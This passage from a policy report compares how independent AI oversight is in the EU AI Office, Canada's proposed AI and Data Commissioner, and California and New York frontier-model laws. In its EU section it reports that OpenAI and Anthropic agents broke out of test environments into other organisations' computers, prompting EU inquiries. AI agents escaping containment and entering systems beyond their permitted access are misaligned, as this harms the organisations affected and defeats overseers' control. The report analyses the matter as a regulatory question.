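National authorities enforce the Act against most other AI systems, such as software for sorting job applications. Article 70 requires them to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". This requirement is weaker than EU data protection law, which forbids supervisory authorities to take instructions from anyone, but officials can still cite it if a minister tries to influence a case.

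The Act does not require the same of the AI Office. The EU's treaties do require the Commission to be completely independent, and they forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. That rule protects Virkkunen from pressure by the French or US government, but it does not protect the Office's testers from pressure by her, because they legally belong to the same institution.

The strongest protections for independence apply to the scientific panel, whose members only advise. The Act requires them to be independent of AI developers and forbids them to take instructions from anyone. The regulation that set up the panel also calls for their declarations of interest to be made public. However, the Commission selects the experts and can renew their terms after two years, so a member who wants to stay on has some reason not to annoy it.

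So the Act gives a claim to independence to the official who checks a recruitment program in Lisbon or Riga, but not to the one who evaluates the most dangerous models. One defence is that the Act had to spell out independence for national authorities because each belongs to a government with its own interests, whereas the treaties already guarantee the Commission's independence. This is a fair point about outside pressure, but it doesn't address what happens when a commissioner wants a test delayed or a finding toned down.

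### More power under the 2026 amendments

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment enlarged the AI Office's role, though its delays for high-risk systems drew most of the attention. According to an unofficial copy of the earlier text, *Article 75*, the Office could already supervise AI systems whose developer had also built the underlying model. It now has sole authority to supervise them, even when two companies in the same group divide the work. The amendment also gave it authority over AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some areas, including critical infrastructure, policing and the courts.

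This matters for frontier models because people mostly meet them inside a product, such as a chatbot from the same company. Over such products the Office can now:

- enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff;
- impose payments for each day that a company fails to comply;
- recover the costs of an investigation from a company that broke the rules;
- order a company to give it access to a system and explain how it works.

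If a developer refused to withdraw a model, the Commission might have more success acting against the chatbot, provided the chatbot itself broke the Act.

The amendments also protect companies by requiring the Office to set out its preliminary findings, respect the companies' right to a defence and publish its decisions with the names of the parties. The articles on models do not require the Office to publish its decisions. National authorities gained some leverage too. When one of them asks the Office to look into a product, the Office must say within four months whether it will act and, if not, why.

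The amending law contains almost nothing on the Office's independence. It requires "adequate resources" for the Office, subject to the EU's normal budget procedure, but it does not give the Office's head a fixed term or bar political instructions. The EU has so far given the Office more powers without separating it from the politicians who run the Commission.

The Commission is still writing the detailed rules. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft under which each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years. The draft would let companies see the Office's file only through outside advisers.

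### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission began enforcement with few specialists. In June Virkkunen told the European Parliament that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people in late July. Days later the Commission announced 38 more staff for the Office, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). By comparison, Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff, although it has no power to compel anyone.

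Enforcement started just after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. Both companies had told the Commission before they told the public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, which cites Reuters. On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

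In September a Commission spokesman said that it was high time developers got their most advanced models under control, and that the Commission could restrict or recall a model in extreme cases. The Commission was also building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until the test environments are ready, the Office will depend heavily on what developers and outside experts tell it.

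*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that by October the Commission was investigating the two companies' incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Office found the documents insufficient.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing.

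The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers. The Commission had not fined OpenAI or Anthropic.

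Ministerial bodies are supposed to be quick, but the AI Office, which works directly for a politician, took more than three months after its first questions to come close to opening a formal case. Lutnick gave Anthropic about 90 minutes. The comparison is a little unfair, since the European cases concern past conduct, while in Anthropic's case officials wanted a product off the market that evening.

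The law may explain part of the delay. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Lawyers cited by Constantin think this puts the incidents outside the Act's scope. Bloomberg's sources suggest getting around the exemption by treating the escapes as a failure to assess risk. KultureGeek notes that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks covers those arising from a model's development. If the Court accepted that reading, the Commission could examine how a company tests its models. Otherwise, an important danger of 2026 would fall largely outside the Act, and moving the AI Office to a new institution would not change that.

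### Why some people want a separate agency

During the negotiations over the Act in 2023, the European Parliament proposed an AI Office as an independent EU body with its own legal personality and a management board. It would mostly have advised and coordinated, while national authorities enforced the Act. The final law kept the name but put the Office inside the Commission and gave the Commission the powers over general-purpose models. Parliament's proposal for independence is more relevant now because the Office has far more responsibility than it would have had under that proposal.

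Supporters of an agency can point first to the Commission's interest in promoting AI. In October 2025 Virkkunen announced a European Frontier AI initiative, with EU-wide competitions to develop frontier models, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*. If a winner's model later failed a safety test, the commissioner who had launched the competition would be responsible for the case against it. The Office itself has the same conflict. Its staff reported on both enforcement and "innovation work" at a meeting in November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Britain at least took the promotion of AI away from its testers when it set up its institute.

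The risk that the Commission will be too lenient is smaller while the leading developers are American. A Commission that wants to promote European AI has little reason to go easy on OpenAI, and could be tempted to treat it more harshly. But a company in Paris or San Francisco would have equal grounds for wanting a regulator that does not also promote European AI.

Trade pressure could discourage the Commission from enforcing the AI Act. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Bloomberg expects formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic to add to the tension. The commissioners who would approve an AI fine are also responsible for the EU's trade talks, so they could give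 up a fine in exchange for a trade concession without any written record.

Researchers and campaign groups were worried enough about this to write to Virkkunen and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, before enforcement began, asking them to use the powers "with confidence and resolve". So far there is no evidence that Washington has stopped an AI case. The Google fine suggests that the Commission can take a difficult decision when it wants to, but outsiders cannot easily tell the reason for the long wait over OpenAI and Anthropic. If the regulator were an agency with a protected director and no part in trade policy, they could at least rule out trade concerns.

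### What the treaties, the college and the Court can answer

The usual legal objection to an agency comes from Meroni, a 1958 case in which the Court of Justice held that an EU institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers to another body, but not a wide discretion to make policy. Deciding how much AI risk Europe should accept looks very much like making policy, so an agency's power to withdraw any model it thought dangerous might be struck down if challenged.

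The limit on delegation still lets EU agencies hold significant powers. In 2014 the Court upheld the EU financial markets agency's power to restrict certain trades in an emergency, because the law set precise conditions and the courts could review the decisions. The same agency supervises credit rating firms and can fine them. An AI agency could probably test models, demand information and punish clear breaches of duty. The power to order a model's withdrawal would be harder to delegate, unless the law defined the grounds much more tightly than "necessary and appropriate".

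Defenders of the present system also argue that the college already works rather like a board, because Virkkunen cannot quietly excuse a company if enough of her colleagues object, and commissioners' terms do not depend on one national election. But boards are useful to regulators partly because they keep other interests out of decisions, and the college includes the commissioners for trade, industry and defence. They all have a legitimate say, though their jobs do not require any knowledge of model testing.

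Judicial review is a better answer, but it mostly protects companies from excessive enforcement. A developer can ask the Court to strike down a fine or an order to withdraw a model. A hospital that fears an attack would struggle to make the Commission investigate, because the Act lets the Commission decide whether to do so. The Court therefore offers the public little help when a commissioner fails to act, which is the failure that political pressure to drop a case would cause.

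Replacing the Office could also take years. The Commission proposed the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority in 2021, and it will not supervise banks directly until 2028. Seven years is a long time in AI, and the Office might lose staff and momentum while governments argued over where to base its successor.

One possible compromise is to follow the EU's system for medicines. Scientists at the European Medicines Agency assess a drug and publish their opinion, and the Commission then decides whether to authorise it. If the Commission departs from the opinion, it must explain why. A similar body for AI could evaluate models and publish its findings, while the Commission kept the power to restrict the models. This would fit easily within the EU treaties because the Commission would keep its discretion. Commissioners could still give way to a trade threat, but the scientists' warning would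 already be public.

A smaller change, without creating a new agency, could be to amend the Act to forbid anyone from instructing the Office's evaluators about a finding, and to require the Office to publish its reasons when it closes an alert from the scientific panel. National authorities can already demand an explanation when the Office declines one of their requests about a product. It seems reasonable to give the panel's 60 scientists at least the same right when they warn about a dangerous model.

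### The six questions

The EU has the fullest legal powers of the three governments examined so far, and the clearest right of appeal. The Commission still controls both the evaluation and the decision that follows it.

| Question | Evaluation | Release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes? | The Commission appoints the Office's staff and selects the scientific panel for renewable two-year terms. | National governments nominate commissioners and the European Parliament approves them together. The Commission's president can make one resign. |
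| Who sets the budget? | The Parliament and member states set the EU budget, and the Commission allots the Office its share. The Act requires "adequate resources". | The same budget pays for enforcement. |
| Who can direct the work? | Virkkunen and the Commission can direct the Office. Nobody may instruct the panel. | The college. Governments may not instruct commissioners, but they can press them. |
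| Who controls publication? | The Commission. The articles on evaluating models contain no duty to publish results. | The Office must publish its decisions against AI products. The articles on models contain no matching duty. |
| Who decides? | The Office, after consulting the AI Board. | The developer decides on launch. The Commission can then request restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines. |
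| Who can review? | The Court can review a formal decision, and outside researchers can repeat some tests on models already on sale. | The Court can review the Commission's decisions and change its fines, but it offers little remedy when the Commission chooses not to act. |

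## Canada's proposed AI and Data Commissioner: an official reporting to the industry minister

In June 2022, before any country had an AI safety institute, Canada's government proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The act would have let the industry minister order companies to stop using dangerous AI systems, with help from a commissioner who would be one of the minister's officials. It lapsed in January 2025, so nobody ever made a decision under it. Critics argued that a minister who promotes AI should not also police it, and the government responded by redrafting the commissioner's job. The two drafts show how much independence the government was willing to give the commissioner under pressure, and what it kept for the minister.

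### What the bill gave the minister

The act was part of Bill C-27, whose other parts dealt with privacy. Law professor Scassa (2023) writes in *Regulating AI in Canada* that the act surprised many people because the government had held no public consultation on it. Its main duties applied to "high-impact" AI systems, a term the cabinet would define later.

Three lawyers, Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice (2023), in *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27*, merged the bill's text with the changes that the government later proposed. In the original version, the minister had these powers:

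- Audits: if the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken the act, the minister could order it to audit itself or hire an independent auditor, at its own expense.
- Corrective orders: the minister could make an audited company deal with whatever the audit had found.
- Stop orders: the minister could make a company stop using or supplying a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm.
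- Publication: the minister could publish a company's breaches, and could warn the public of imminent harm without the company's consent. Confidential business information had to stay secret.

The commissioner had no powers of their own in the original bill. Section 33 allowed but did not require the minister to designate a senior official of the department as commissioner, whose role was to assist the minister. The minister could then delegate any power under this part of the act, including the power to issue stop orders, except the power to make regulations. A later minister could have taken the delegated powers back. The commissioner had no fixed term and no protection from removal.

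The title "commissioner" was a little misleading. Canada's existing Privacy Commissioner is an officer of Parliament whom a minister cannot dismiss, but the AI commissioner would have been closer to the head of a departmental unit. The minister could also have set up an advisory committee and chosen whether to publish its advice.

Scassa links this design to the government's wish for "agile" regulation. The government left many of the act's main terms to regulations and kept oversight in the minister's office. She argues that agility should instead mean helping regulators respond flexibly to evidence, and that a law a minister can easily adjust may not be one regulators can apply well.

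### The promoter as enforcer

The industry minister was also responsible for helping Canada's AI companies grow. Jim Balsillie, a former co-chief executive of the company that made the BlackBerry, told MPs that the act would be "operated by the promoter of AI, who is also the regulator", according to openparliament.ca. Another witness called the arrangement "prone to regulatory capture", according to a House of Commons transcript. Brad Vis, a Conservative MP, worried that a commissioner who reported directly to the minister would be caught between economic development and protecting the public, according to openparliament.ca. The same complaint had been made about nuclear power in Japan, where one ministry both promoted the industry and oversaw its safety until the Fukushima accident.

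The minister might have had to act against a company that the department had funded, a conflict that the European Commission's competitions for frontier models could also create. An order against a foreign competitor could also have looked like favouritism.

The best argument for the bill was probably that expertise was scarce. Vis himself said it was well known that the government lacked the intellectual capacity to regulate AI, and a new agency would have had to compete with the industry department for the few people who understood the subject. But while scarcity is a reason for the commissioner to share staff with the department, it doesn't explain why the minister should be able to overrule those staff on a particular company.

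### How far the amendments went

On 28 November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent the Commons industry committee the full text of his amendments. In a guide to them, his department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED, 2023), acknowledged that some people saw a conflict between enforcement and the department's economic priorities. It proposed giving the commissioner powers that the minister could not take back simply by ending a delegation.

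The amendments would have let the commissioner conduct audits as well as order them, and also enter business premises, copy data and test AI systems. They also brought general-purpose systems into the act, so these powers would have covered frontier models. A developer would have had to test its safeguards before launch and have a qualified third party check that it had met the act's requirements. It would not have needed government approval to launch.

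The strongest protection was in a new section 15.1. The minister could ask the commissioner to audit a company, but the commissioner had to refuse, with written reasons, if there were no reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. A refusal would have limited the minister's powers, because the minister could make a corrective order only against a company that had been audited. Without an audit, the minister could still stop a high-impact or general-purpose system, but only on reasonable grounds to believe that it created a risk of imminent and serious harm.

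The minister could have got around this protection, however, because the minister would have exercised the commissioner's powers whenever the post was vacant. The commissioner still had no protection from removal, so a minister who disliked a refusal could have ended the official's designation, left the post empty and decided personally whether there were grounds for an audit. Nothing in the act would have prevented this, although the opposition would surely have objected.

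A minister could also have ignored an audit that found a serious danger. The commissioner could recommend improvements to a company's risk procedures and share information with other regulators, but only the minister could order a system off the market, and the act did not require the minister to explain a decision to do nothing. The minister also kept the power to publish breaches. The commissioner had to publish a report by 1 July each year on the previous calendar year, so a problem discovered in January might not have appeared in a report for almost 18 months.

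ISED wrote that the commissioner "would still sit within ISED" but could carry out "key statutory functions independently". This fairly describes the investigations, at least while the minister tolerated the commissioner. But the amendments left the most important individual decisions with a politician, so the commissioner lacked operational independence over them. Byrne's committee later proposed giving such decisions in Britain to a separate regulator.

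### A commissioner for Parliament, or a tribunal

Most of the alternatives before Parliament started with how the commissioner would be appointed. The Dais, a policy institute in Toronto, proposed in its *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* that the commissioner be independent of the minister, ideally appointed by Parliament, and have enough money and staff. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic in Ottawa, asked in *Planned Obsolescence* for an independent regulator to administer and enforce the whole act. This would have moved the power to issue stop orders, as well as the power to order audits, from the minister to the regulator.

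A commissioner appointed by Parliament could have criticised a minister without fear of dismissal. But Parliament would also have had to provide the commissioner with engineers, because without them the commissioner would still have depended on the department. Another objection is that voters cannot hold an officer of Parliament responsible for a wrong decision.

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights* recommended making the commissioner an independent agent of Parliament and having a separate tribunal impose penalties, so that the same office would not both investigate a company and punish it. Bill C-27 already included a tribunal for its privacy rules, but one witness told MPs that this tribunal was "purpose-built to kill enforcement" because companies could use it to drag out cases. The witness preferred to let the Privacy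 Commissioner impose penalties, with appeals to the Federal Court, according to the evidence on openparliament.ca.

A tribunal would suit fines better than stop orders. A decision on a fine can take a year, but a system that helps people hack into hospitals should not stay on sale that long awaiting a ruling. A commissioner with emergency powers, whose orders a tribunal reviewed within days, might have worked for both fines and stop orders.

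None of these proposals specifically called for a board. Their main aim was distance from the minister, which a single office-holder with protection from removal could have provided.

### Did the conflict of interest sink the bill?

The immediate cause of the bill's failure was the end of the parliamentary session. According to Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2022), the bill went to committee in April 2023 and was still there when the session ended on 6 January 2025. Justin Trudeau announced that day that he would resign as prime minister. The bill would have lapsed even if its commissioner had been entirely independent.

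The government's handling of the bill explains much of why it had spent more than 20 months in committee. In September 2023 Champagne described amendments without supplying their text. Tech Newsday's *Champagne squeezed to produce proposed amendments on privacy, AI bills* (2023) reports that opposition MPs stopped a hearing just after the Privacy Commissioner's opening remarks and demanded the text. The full AI amendments arrived two months later, after many witnesses had appeared.

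More than 25 organisations and experts then asked the committee to split the AI act from the privacy bill and start again with a full public consultation, according to OpenMedia's *Advocates urge full public consultation on controversial AI legislation* (2023). They complained in their letter, published by the civil liberties association BCCLA (2023), that witnesses had been forced to divide their limited time between the two subjects. The Speaker had required a separate vote on the AI part at second reading, and MPs sent it to committee with the rest of the bill in April 2023. MPs never held a final vote on either part.

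The Logic's *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa’s AI law still needs work* reports that critics also thought the act was too narrow and wanted it to cover harms to groups as well as individuals. OpenMedia's *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package* quotes a submission in which the Assembly of First Nations objected that the government had not consulted First Nations.

The conflict of interest contributed somewhat to the bill's failure. It was one reason for the amendments, which came late and slowed the bill, and it may have reduced support for the bill among people who wanted AI regulation but not this version. But the commissioner's role was only one of five subjects the amendments covered, so most of them would have been needed anyway. The delays and the end of the session are enough to explain the failure, and there is no good evidence that the bill would have passed with an independent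 commissioner.

The government's later decision to drop the act also suggests that the commissioner's status was not the main obstacle, since ministers could have brought the act back with a more independent commissioner.

### A minister for AI and a commission for privacy

Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, made Evan Solomon Canada's first minister for artificial intelligence in 2025. Global News' *Federal government looking to support Canada’s AI industry* (2026) quotes Solomon telling an audience in Calgary, "My job is to facilitate 'team yes.'" Canada had only a voluntary code for advanced generative AI, according to the same report. In BetaKit's *Q&A* in July 2026, Solomon defended the government's efforts to get Canadians to adopt AI but also said the country needed rules to protect children and personal information.

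He also sponsors Bill C-36, a privacy bill that was at second reading in August 2026, according to the Parliament of Canada. The bill contains no successor to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, as Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation* explains, and it would move oversight of private-sector privacy from the Privacy Commissioner to a new regulator. BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”* reports that the new regulator, the Canadian Digital Safety Commission, would also enforce a law on social media. It could issue binding orders and fine companies up to $10 million or 3 percent of their global revenue.

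Solomon calls the commission "a regulator with teeth", and it would sit outside the department, unlike the AI commissioner proposed in 2023. That commissioner could have ordered an audit but not the withdrawal of a system. But the new commission's job is privacy and online safety, so it might act against a chatbot that misused personal data, but a model that helped someone design a pathogen would probably fall outside its remit.

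Canada still has the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the government set up inside the industry department in November 2024, while Bill C-27 was in committee. The institute advises policymakers, according to Global News' *In his first year as AI minister, what has Evan Solomon accomplished?*, but no act protects it or lets it compel a developer to cooperate. In September 2026, AI minister Evan Solomon told The Canadian Press that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety (*AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*, 2026). Without a testing law, Canada may not be able to do more than advocate.

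A member of the Commons ethics committee asked witnesses what reforms would "insulate our AI oversight" from political cycles and from politicians' lack of knowledge. The member pointed out, as openparliament.ca records, that the AI minister's post was new and might disappear in a later cabinet. The history of Bill C-27 supports the worry, since the Liberals proposed the AI act in 2022 and abandoned it after changing their leader, while still in government.

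A statutory regulator would survive a cabinet reshuffle better than either the commissioner as proposed in 2023 or the present institute. But it would still know too little about frontier models unless Canada also hired people who can test them.

### The six questions

These answers describe the bill with the amendments the government proposed in November 2023. That version would have protected the commissioner's investigations from ministers better than it protected the consequences of those investigations.

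| Question | Evaluation | Release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes? | The minister could designate an official as commissioner. The bill set no term and gave no removal protection. | The prime minister chooses the minister and can replace them. |
| Who sets the budget? | The bill gave the commissioner no separate budget, so the department would have controlled the money. | The department would also have paid for the minister's enforcement work. |
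| Who can direct the work? | The minister could ask for an audit, but the commissioner had to refuse if there were no reasonable grounds. | The minister took the decisions personally. The cabinet could change which uses counted as high-impact. |
| Who controls publication? | The commissioner had to publish an annual report. The minister decided whether to publish breaches. | The minister could warn the public or make a company publish information, but could not reveal business secrets. |
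| Who decides? | The commissioner, or the minister if the post was empty. | The developer decided on launch. The minister could then order it to withdraw a system. |
| Who can review? | The commissioner had to give reasons for disagreeing with a company about whether its system fell under the act. | The bill created no special appeal against a stop order, so a company would have needed ordinary judicial review. |

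## California and New York: a frontier-model board, an attorney general and a financial regulator

California's legislature passed a bill in August 2024 that would have created a board, which none of the main Canadian proposals asked for. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month. California has since divided oversight of frontier models among an emergency office, the attorney general and an agency under the governor. New York has put its oversight office inside a financial regulator led by one person.

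In California and New York, the governor is the closest equivalent of a minister. But voters in both states also elect an attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, whom the governor cannot dismiss. The two states' decisions matter beyond their borders because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California and sell in New York.

### Nine seats on a Board of Frontier Models

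Under the final text of the vetoed bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), three authorities would have chosen the board's nine members:

- The governor, with the state senate's consent, would have appointed five: one member each from the open-source community and the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.
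- The Speaker of the Assembly, the legislature's lower house, would have appointed two academics with expertise in AI.
- The Senate Rules Committee would have appointed two members, for whom the bill specified no background.

The bill forbade members to take instructions from anyone or to hold a financial interest in a company that the board regulated. But each member served at the pleasure of whoever had appointed them, for no more than eight years in a row. A governor could therefore have dismissed the weapons expert after a vote, even though telling the expert how to vote would have been unlawful. The governor appointed five members, a majority, and could appoint and dismiss the executive officer who ran the board's administration. Federal law on removing officials would not have stopped the legislature from giving members fixed terms, because it does not govern state bodies.

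The board would have belonged to the Government Operations Agency, which handles much of the state's internal administration. Each year from 2027, the agency would have set the amount of computing power that brought a model under the law, issued binding rules for auditors, and published guidance on preventing catastrophic harm. The board would have had to approve all three before they took effect, but the bill gave it no power to write rules itself.

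A deadlocked or half-empty board would have done limited damage. If no new threshold was ready by January 2027, the law would have kept covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. A greater weakness was that the board's auditing rules and guidance had to be at least consistent with guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and NIST. Howard Lutnick renamed that institute and narrowed its work in 2025, so a federal politician would have influenced the minimum standard for the rules of a board that was supposed to take no instructions.

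### Who could have stopped a release

The board would have had no say over individual models. Developers would have had to test their own models, and could not have released any that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyber-attack on infrastructure causing $500 million of damage. An outside auditor would have checked each year that the developer was following the law.

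Developers would have sent safety plans, audit reports and notices of serious incidents to the attorney general, who could have asked a court for an injunction. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to the public, the court could also have imposed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. A developer that had spent $200 million on computing would have risked a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation. Only a judge could have forced a developer to stop a release, at the request of the elected attorney general.

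Earlier drafts of the bill included a stronger public body. *SB 1047*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of one draft, describes a Frontier Model Division inside the Government Operations Agency that would oversee developers' testing and audits. The committee proposed putting this division under the new board, and an amended version in LegiScan's *CA SB1047* contained both. A board in charge of the division would have been close to a governing board in the OECD's sense. The final text dropped the division and left the board checking the output of an agency it did not run. The same committee later wrote that the board would "oversee the development of these models", a larger role than the legislature had given it.

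### A veto that was not about the board

In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom did not object to the board, which he mentioned once when describing the bill. He objected to which models the bill covered. He argued that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although a smaller one might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

The board could have addressed only part of that complaint. It and the agency could have lowered the computing-power threshold each year as training methods improved. But the statute fixed the $100 million minimum, adjusting it only for inflation, so a cheap and dangerous model would have stayed outside the law until the legislature amended it. Newsom's objection to the bill's scope had some merit, and his veto is poor evidence for or against boards.

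### SB 53: an emergency office and an elected lawyer

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which does not create a board. The law requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which mainly handles disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The attorney general enforces SB 53 through civil penalties.

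Under SB 53, a developer writes much of the rule that the state enforces, because the law has no general ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. If a developer promises in its plan not to release a model able to help a novice make a pathogen, and then releases one, the attorney general could seek a penalty because the company broke its own plan. If the developer had made no such promise, the attorney general would probably have no case under this law.

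An earlier version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general, according to *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill. The legislature removed that requirement, so officials rely mainly on what developers and whistleblowers tell them.

The Department of Technology recommends updates to the law each year, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). SB 1047 had expressly made its board independent of that department. The board could have given a new threshold legal force by approving it, whereas the department can only advise the legislature.

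An attorney general is an unusual alternative to a minister or a board. The attorney general is one identifiable person whom voters can punish, like a minister, but does not depend on the head of government for the job, like a protected commissioner. However, attorneys general often run for higher office, and those planning a campaign might sue an unpopular AI company too readily or hesitate to sue one that donates to them. Having to prove a violation in court limits politically motivated suits, but it does not stop an attorney general from declining to sue for political reasons.

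### A commission that disappeared from SB 813

In 2026 California again considered a body of appointed members, this time to oversee private assessors instead of developers. State senator Jerry McNerney's bill, SB 813, went through three arrangements, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes. Under the first, the attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have gained some protection in lawsuits. Under the second, a California AI Standards and Safety Commission would have set standards for assessors. Under the third, the legislature gave the work to the Government Operations Agency.

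The commission would have had seven members with four-year terms. In the June draft, the governor chose five, and the other two seats went to the attorney general and the head of the state accountancy board, or their designees. Encode, an AI advocacy group, objected that no single branch of government should have undue influence over such a body. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that McNerney then agreed to amendments giving the Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee one appointment each. But the amendments also let the governor choose an accountant in place of the head of the accountancy board, so the governor would still have appointed four of the seven members.

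The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the idea on other grounds, arguing that "no seven individuals can reasonably be expected to possess the collective expertise" to judge AI in medicine, finance, transport and other fields. It also asked whether the commission's standards would bind companies in practice without going through the state's normal rule-making process.

The second objection was a fair request for procedure. The first would apply equally to the secretary who heads the Government Operations Agency, one person whom nobody expects to know medicine, finance and transport. Any such body has to rely on staff and outside specialists. The committee had suggested adding staff or using working groups to develop standards for particular fields. The signed law requires working groups but drops the members who would have judged between their recommendations. The bill's published versions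 include no explanation for this, so it is unclear whether the Chamber's argument, the cost or the governor's preference was decisive.

### Who approves the verifiers, and who removes them

Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, presents SB 813 as a way for California to lead while Washington is "unable or unwilling" to act.

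The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) creates a category of "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. By January 2028 the agency must publish the criteria for designation and write the procedures for suspending or ending it. Possible grounds include false statements, conflicts of interest, weak cybersecurity and any conduct that reasonably calls the organisation's objectivity into question. The secretary in charge of the agency serves at the governor's pleasure.

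AB 1405 covers AI auditors in general. The signed text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the agency to open a public register of auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit the controls that a company needs to comply with state AI law. The agency can investigate reports of misconduct and remove an auditor from the register, after giving written notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision.

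Complaints against accountants follow a different route. If the agency finds that a licensed accountant has broken the rules, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures. Although California removed a commission from SB 813, it let an existing board discipline one group of AI auditors.

The agency estimated that an earlier version of the register would cost between $5 million and $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). At the upper end, California would spend about as much on keeping a list of auditors and handling complaints as the federal government spends on its whole testing centre. Auditors' fees are meant to cover the cost, but the legislature still has to approve the spending.

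SB 813 expressly does not require a developer to hire a verifier before building or releasing a model. If someone later sues over harm the model caused, the court can treat an audit as relevant evidence, so a developer might pay for one anyway.

### New York's superintendent

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It places an office for frontier developers in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks, insurers and cryptocurrency companies. The department has no governing board. Its powers belong to a superintendent appointed by the governor with the state senate's consent, so the AI office in effect answers to one official.

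Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, according to Governor Kathy Hochul's December 2025 announcement of the law. The office will publish an annual report, can make rules, and recovers its costs from the developers. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to report or makes false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

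The office cannot block the release of a model, even one that can find security holes in a bank. The version of the act that the legislature passed in June 2025 forbade developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the changes that Hochul negotiated removed the ban. Developers have to file information about themselves with the office, but they don't have to show that a model is safe. The department's superintendent does have the power to halt a cryptocurrency, and in 2023 the department ordered a company called Paxos to stop issuing one.

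New York's office has one clear advantage over California's arrangement. If developers' incident reports are vague, the superintendent can write a rule about what they must contain. California's Department of Technology would have to recommend a change to SB 53 and wait for the legislature to pass it.

### Appointment, expertise and capture

All of these arrangements give the governor a large share of control. The governor would have appointed a majority of the members of the two proposed bodies, and under the laws now in place the governor chooses the secretary or superintendent in charge. The vetoed board would have spread appointments the most, since the legislature would have appointed four of its members. Those four could have dissented, but the governor's appointees could have outvoted them.

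The board's main strength was its expertise. Its reserved seats covered most of the dangers that frontier testers worry about, and a weapons specialist could have spotted a meaningless requirement in the guidance that an administrator would miss. Smith's warning about experts who govern their own fields alone would have applied to the board, though its two unreserved seats reduced the problem slightly.

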